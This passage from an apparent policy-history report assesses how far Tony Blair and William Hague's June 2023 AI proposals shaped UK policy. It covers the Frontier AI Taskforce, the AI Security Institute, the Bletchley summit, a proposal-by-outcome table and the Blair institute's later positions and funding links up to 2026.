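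The founding document does not fully support his account. It named effects on society as one of the four areas for early evaluations and included biased outputs in its list. The new name therefore confirmed that AISI's job was narrower than its original one, although some of the social research continued. In 2025 AISI published a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

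A larger change followed in July 2026, when the new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, created his own AI taskforce. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* named Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, as its chair, reporting directly to the prime minister. The taskforce reports to Narayan and the cabinet secretary, the head of the civil service. Ministers again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. They also decided to move AISI from DSIT to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, where the taskforce sits.

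Burnham's taskforce is mainly meant to improve public services and economic growth, so it resembles the body that Sunak announced in April 2023 more than the one Hogarth ran. Putting it beside AISI reunites the two kinds of work that Sunak's government separated at Bletchley, which is closer to the taskforce Blair and Hague described. Jade Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer, became both AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

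The move gives AISI a shorter route to the prime minister but no new powers. It may also take time to complete. At the end of November, the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described AISI as part of DSIT.

### The proposals and the outcomes

The verdicts below measure only how closely government policy matched the proposals. "Adopted" means the government did what Blair and Hague had asked, whatever its reasons. "Already under way" means it had announced the policy before their report.

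| Proposal | Request in June 2023 | End of 2023 | December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Taskforce lead reports directly to the prime minister | Hogarth reports to the prime minister and technology secretary | Vallance reports to the prime minister; AISI assigned to the prime minister's office | Already under way |
| Taskforce funding | Urgent review of the £100 million; protection from Treasury processes | Yearly funding for AISI for the rest of the decade, if still needed | £360 million of backing, plus £120 million pledged in October | Partly adopted |
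| Public laboratory | Sentinel, with special legal freedoms and enough money to matter globally | AISI, inside DSIT | AISI, with about 100 staff in May | Partly adopted |
| Regulatory role | International regulator within five years | None | None | Not adopted |
| Compulsory company access | Pledges first, possibly a legal duty later | Pledges only | Pledges only | Not adopted; pledges already under way |
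| International membership | Allies join Sentinel | Partnerships with the US and Singapore | Similar bodies in ten other countries | Partly adopted |
| Principles agreed with China | Global principles without legal force | Bletchley Declaration | Declaration still in place; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Adopted |
| UN framework | New framework for the most urgent dangers | Support for the UN's existing advisory body | Plans for a global code through the G20 | Not adopted |
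| Computing capacity | 30,000 accelerators; exascale machine within a year | £300 million research network | £1.6 billion for sovereign AI | Partly adopted |
| AI Council and the Turing | Dissolve the Council; end the Turing's AI work | AISI to work closely with the Turing | Turing still open | Not adopted for the Turing; unclear for the Council |

The government's announcement of AISI called the Alan Turing Institute "the national institute for data science and AI", and the Turing's chief executive welcomed AISI. The AI Council's position is less clear. AISI's founding document gave the Council no role, and AISI took over the Taskforce's External Advisory Board, whose members came from fields such as national security and computer science.

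In November 2023 the government promised to raise Britain's AI supercomputing capacity thirtyfold, through a £300 million network that included new machines in Bristol and Cambridge. This is not directly comparable with the tenfold increase Blair and Hague had requested, because the government was multiplying the capacity Britain already had, while they were multiplying the 3,000 accelerators it planned to buy. AISI got priority access to the network, which matters more for safety testing than the national total. The announcement did not mention the exascale machine. The £1.6 billion for sovereign AI does not show how close Britain has come to 30,000 accelerators for researchers.

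Blair and Hague's UN framework has made the least progress of their diplomatic proposals. Participants at Bletchley welcomed the UN AI advisory body's work but did not start treaty negotiations. Breese reports that Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" on AI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on a global convention to accompany it. The G20 includes the United States and China, whose developers matter most. But it cannot make the binding rules that Blair and Hague wanted from the UN, so each government would choose whether to apply a code.

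## What did the Blair institute say afterwards, and how much credit can it claim?

The Blair institute said very little in public about the decisions Sunak's government took after June 2023. In its most detailed comment on AISI, made in September 2024 after Sunak had left office, it argued against giving AISI the regulatory role that Blair and Hague had planned for Sentinel. The institute has claimed little credit for Sunak's policy, and no minister is known to have credited it with a decision.

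### Comments in 2023

Blair expected little of the Bletchley summit. At the Chatham House event on 28 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the world needed a new paradigm for AI safety. When a researcher in the audience asked what that meant, Blair replied that "we'll be lucky to get a new paradigm out of a summit". He would settle for a meeting that showed politicians how big the problem was.

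He also repeated the request that the Taskforce report to the prime minister. He did not mention Hogarth or the reporting line that ministers had announced ten days earlier, although this was an obvious moment to claim a success for the report.

There is no known statement by Blair, Hague or the Blair institute on Hogarth's appointment or the launch of AISI, though both men speak and write so often that one of them may have made a passing remark. The summit's guest list, on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) page, includes 46 academic and civil society bodies, among them the Alan Turing Institute, but not the Blair institute.

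The fullest response came from James Phillips, one of the report's four writers, in the Spectator magazine four days before the summit. Writing under his own name as a former Downing Street adviser, Phillips (2023) said in *Mind games* that the government had done "a decent job of being ahead of the curve" by hosting the summit. But he objected that companies chose their own evaluators and assessed a model only after building it, which did nothing to slow the race between them.

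Phillips wanted an independent body to audit the next generation of models before release. He also suggested capping the computing power used in training, fitting "kill switches" to advanced models, and controlling AI development through an international laboratory. The laboratory would have had more power than Sentinel, which was meant to examine models built by others. AISI opened a few days later and met his demand for outside testers, but companies could still refuse an audit or ignore the result.

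### The 2024 paper on AISI

On 12 September 2024, ten weeks after Labour won the general election, the Blair institute published a position paper on the AI bill that the new government was drafting. Two of the institute's staff wrote it with four outside researchers, including Helen Margetts, who was director of public policy at the Alan Turing Institute, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been a senior adviser to the technology secretary. People from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several research organisations contributed, without necessarily agreeing with every point.

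The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended making AISI an arm's-length body, which government funds but ministers do not run from day to day. It added that AISI "should not become a regulator". A press release the next day, *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024), listed AISI's independence among the main recommendations. The paper cited press reports that DSIT already intended to make this change, so on this point the Blair institute was supporting a plan the government was thought to have.

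The paper's main argument against making AISI a regulator was that regulatory powers would damage the companies' trust in it. AISI had a productive relationship with the companies because they respected its technical skill. The paper compared AISI to Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which sets measurement standards but does not regulate anyone. The paper also argued that the science of testing was too young for Parliament to fix technical requirements in law.

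Britain's weak bargaining position made them cautious too. Most frontier AI came from abroad, so delaying a model's release in Britain alone would do little for safety. If Britain demanded very deep access to models, other governments might do the same, and companies would find it harder to protect their secrets.

The argument from trust is weaker than it looks, because AISI would still have helped to police the companies. The paper proposed that AISI monitor whether the companies kept their commitments and publish the results. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcing, but ministers might temporarily get powers to penalise companies based on AISI's evidence. A company that could be fined over AISI's findings would have good reason to be guarded with AISI, whoever imposed the fine.

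The 2024 paper separated the research and regulation that Blair and Hague had wanted to combine in Sentinel, and left open whether Britain would eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI. It kept part of one idea from Sentinel. Blair and Hague had wanted companies to pass Sentinel's evaluations before selling their most capable models to governments, and the 2024 paper listed exclusion from government contracts among the possible penalties.

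Circumstances explain some of the change. In June 2023 Blair and Hague were designing a new laboratory, whereas by 2024 AISI existed and could lose the access it had. The conclusion also suited the AI companies that contributed. But the contributors also included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, neither of which sells AI models.

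The paper also recommended more money for ordinary regulators. By its figures, the government had set aside £10 million to improve their AI skills and £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. The paper suggested that Britain need not retest a model already tested in another country that had signed the Bletchley Declaration and its successor from the Seoul summit. This would have saved money but made Britain rely more on American testers. That reliance has looked riskier since the White House held up AISI's access to new models in September 2026.

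Ministers have not taken the paper's main advice. The 2024 paper warned against describing AISI's role "solely in national-security terms", but five months later Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. In June 2026 AISI's website still placed it within DSIT, "in the heart of the UK government". The following month ministers decided to move it to the prime minister's office, although the paper had asked for "limited political control".

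The Blair institute is not known to have commented on either the new name or the move. Its later work has been mostly about getting governments to use AI. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva, in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, report that Blair told Kyle privately after the 2024 election that there was "no other solution to productivity". In January 2026 the institute's press release *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* promoted a paper arguing that AI sovereignty does not require self-sufficiency. Blair and Hague had been more worried about dependence on foreign suppliers in February 2023. The institute's *Insights* page for 2026 lists a paper on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and work as promised, but presents it as a way to give people the confidence to adopt AI.

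### Do the dates fit?

The June 2023 report came too late to cause most of Sunak's programme, which ministers had already announced. Blair and Hague acknowledged this in their foreword, where they asked for a "speeding up and scaling up of the welcome initiatives already announced".

Hogarth's appointment came five days after the report. DIGIT, a technology news site, mentioned the two together and said the appointment came amid calls for a more responsive government. But five days was very little time to choose an investor with large AI holdings and agree terms with him.

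The report is more likely to have influenced AISI, because AISI opened twenty weeks after the report and ministers had announced nothing like it before. The expansion of public computing power in November also came late enough for the report to have affected it. But AISI grew out of the existing Taskforce, and the AI Council had proposed similar testing in April.

The Blair institute may have played a larger role than the publication dates suggest. It began work on the June report soon after the February one came out, while ministers were still designing the Taskforce, and could have shared its ideas privately. The February report also came before the Taskforce, but the AI Council had asked ministers to build national capability even earlier.

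### Personal links

Phillips is the clearest link between the report and Downing Street. According to Research Professional News' *James Phillips says funding agency must be protected from Treasury ‘meddling’*, he was a special adviser to Boris Johnson from April 2020 to September 2022. He left the month before Sunak became prime minister. In the same article, he said the Advanced Research and Invention Agency "could not be in better hands" after the appointment of its chief executive and of Matt Clifford as chair. Clifford later advised Sunak on the Taskforce and the summit.

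Phillips's career also suggests that the Blair institute took ideas from government. He wrote in the Spectator that his team in Downing Street had often spoken to AI researchers, some of whom were frightened by what they were building and did not know how to control it. By his account, then, people in Downing Street were hearing about loss of control before he helped to write the report. Rajkumar, too, had advised the technology secretary before he co-wrote the 2024 paper.

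The report's other contacts overlapped heavily with the government's. At least thirteen of the eighteen people whom Blair and Hague thanked worked for organisations on the summit's guest list, including Google DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Faculty, a British AI company. The institute was therefore talking to people the government took seriously, but ministers could also hear from them directly.

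Critics argue that the Blair institute has a financial interest in promoting AI and unusual access to officials. Geoghegan and colleagues report that Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, has given or pledged it £257 million. They also describe a new unit building AI tools to sell to governments, jointly led by Benedict Macon-Cooney, another of the June report's writers. Shone (2026) reported in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* that the institute hired the official leading the government's AI programme, then seconded that person back to the same job. The institute declined to comment on Geoghegan and colleagues' findings. Neither investigation ties Ellison's money to Sunak's decisions, and the tool-building began after 2023. But the link with Ellison is older. The Tony Blair Institute's *Financial Statements for the Year Ending 31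 December 2022* (2023) describe a health partnership with a medical institute named after him.

### Who has claimed or given credit?

The Blair institute does claim credit for its work elsewhere. The published summary of its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2023* (2024) describes a "leading role" in shaping the agenda of COP28, that year's UN climate conference, and faster delivery of medicines and documents in Kenya as a result of the institute's work. On AI, it mentions a growing reputation for thought leadership but not the Taskforce, Bletchley or AISI. Summaries leave a lot out, but a role in any of these would have been an impressive achievement to include.

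Staff biographies offer little evidence that the institute influenced policy. The biography of Zandermann, who contributed to the June report, calls the report "influential" but gives no example of anyone it influenced. edie's conference speaker profile, *Benedict Macon-Cooney*, credits him with leading the series of reports but does not say that they affected policy. Phillips did not claim any effect on policy in the Spectator either, and attributed the government's decision to set up the Taskforce to concern about the speed of AI progress.

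Chloe Smith praised the report in her recorded message to the Chatham House event, which is the closest thing to an acknowledgement from a minister. She also talked at length about Hogarth, the Taskforce and the summit, but did not connect any of them to the report.

UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement made a week after the summit, justified the government's approach by the speed of AI development, which it attributed partly to greater computing power. No known speech, parliamentary record or government paper credits the Blair institute with any of these decisions.

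The institute may still have influenced the government. Governments often take ideas from think tanks without naming them, and a Conservative prime minister had little to gain by thanking Tony Blair. But Hague's name on the cover would have made the report easier to credit, and Smith was willing to praise it in public.

### Who else influenced Sunak?

The heads of the AI companies could speak to Sunak directly. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. This may refer to the Downing Street meeting of 24 May. Sunak told The New York Times in 2026 that AISI grew out of that meeting.

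By the time of that interview Sunak had a connection to Anthropic, whose chief executive had been at the meeting. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, cleared him to become a paid, part-time senior adviser to the company. Sunak said he would give the money to charity. The committee found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the job, and called him the "driving force" behind the summit.

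The job is a reason for some caution about his memory of how much the executives influenced him, but not about what they discussed, because the joint statement issued on the day of the meeting mentions existential threats.

Clifford's account is less open to this objection because it is earlier. He gave it to a House of Commons committee in November 2023. In a letter published by UK Parliament in 2026, the committee's chair expressed concern about Clifford's appointment to "a global lobbying role", but that came almost three years after his evidence.

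Other researchers had a stake in the same decisions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) puts the summit and AISI at the top of its list of the year's major events, and GovAI attended the summit at Bletchley. Its attendance is no better evidence of its influence than Smith's compliment is of the Blair institute's. But some proposals in the Blair institute's report came from other organisations, such as the safeguards on computing power, which came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. If a minister had adopted one of these after June 2023, the idea could have come from the report, the organisation that first proposed it, or both.
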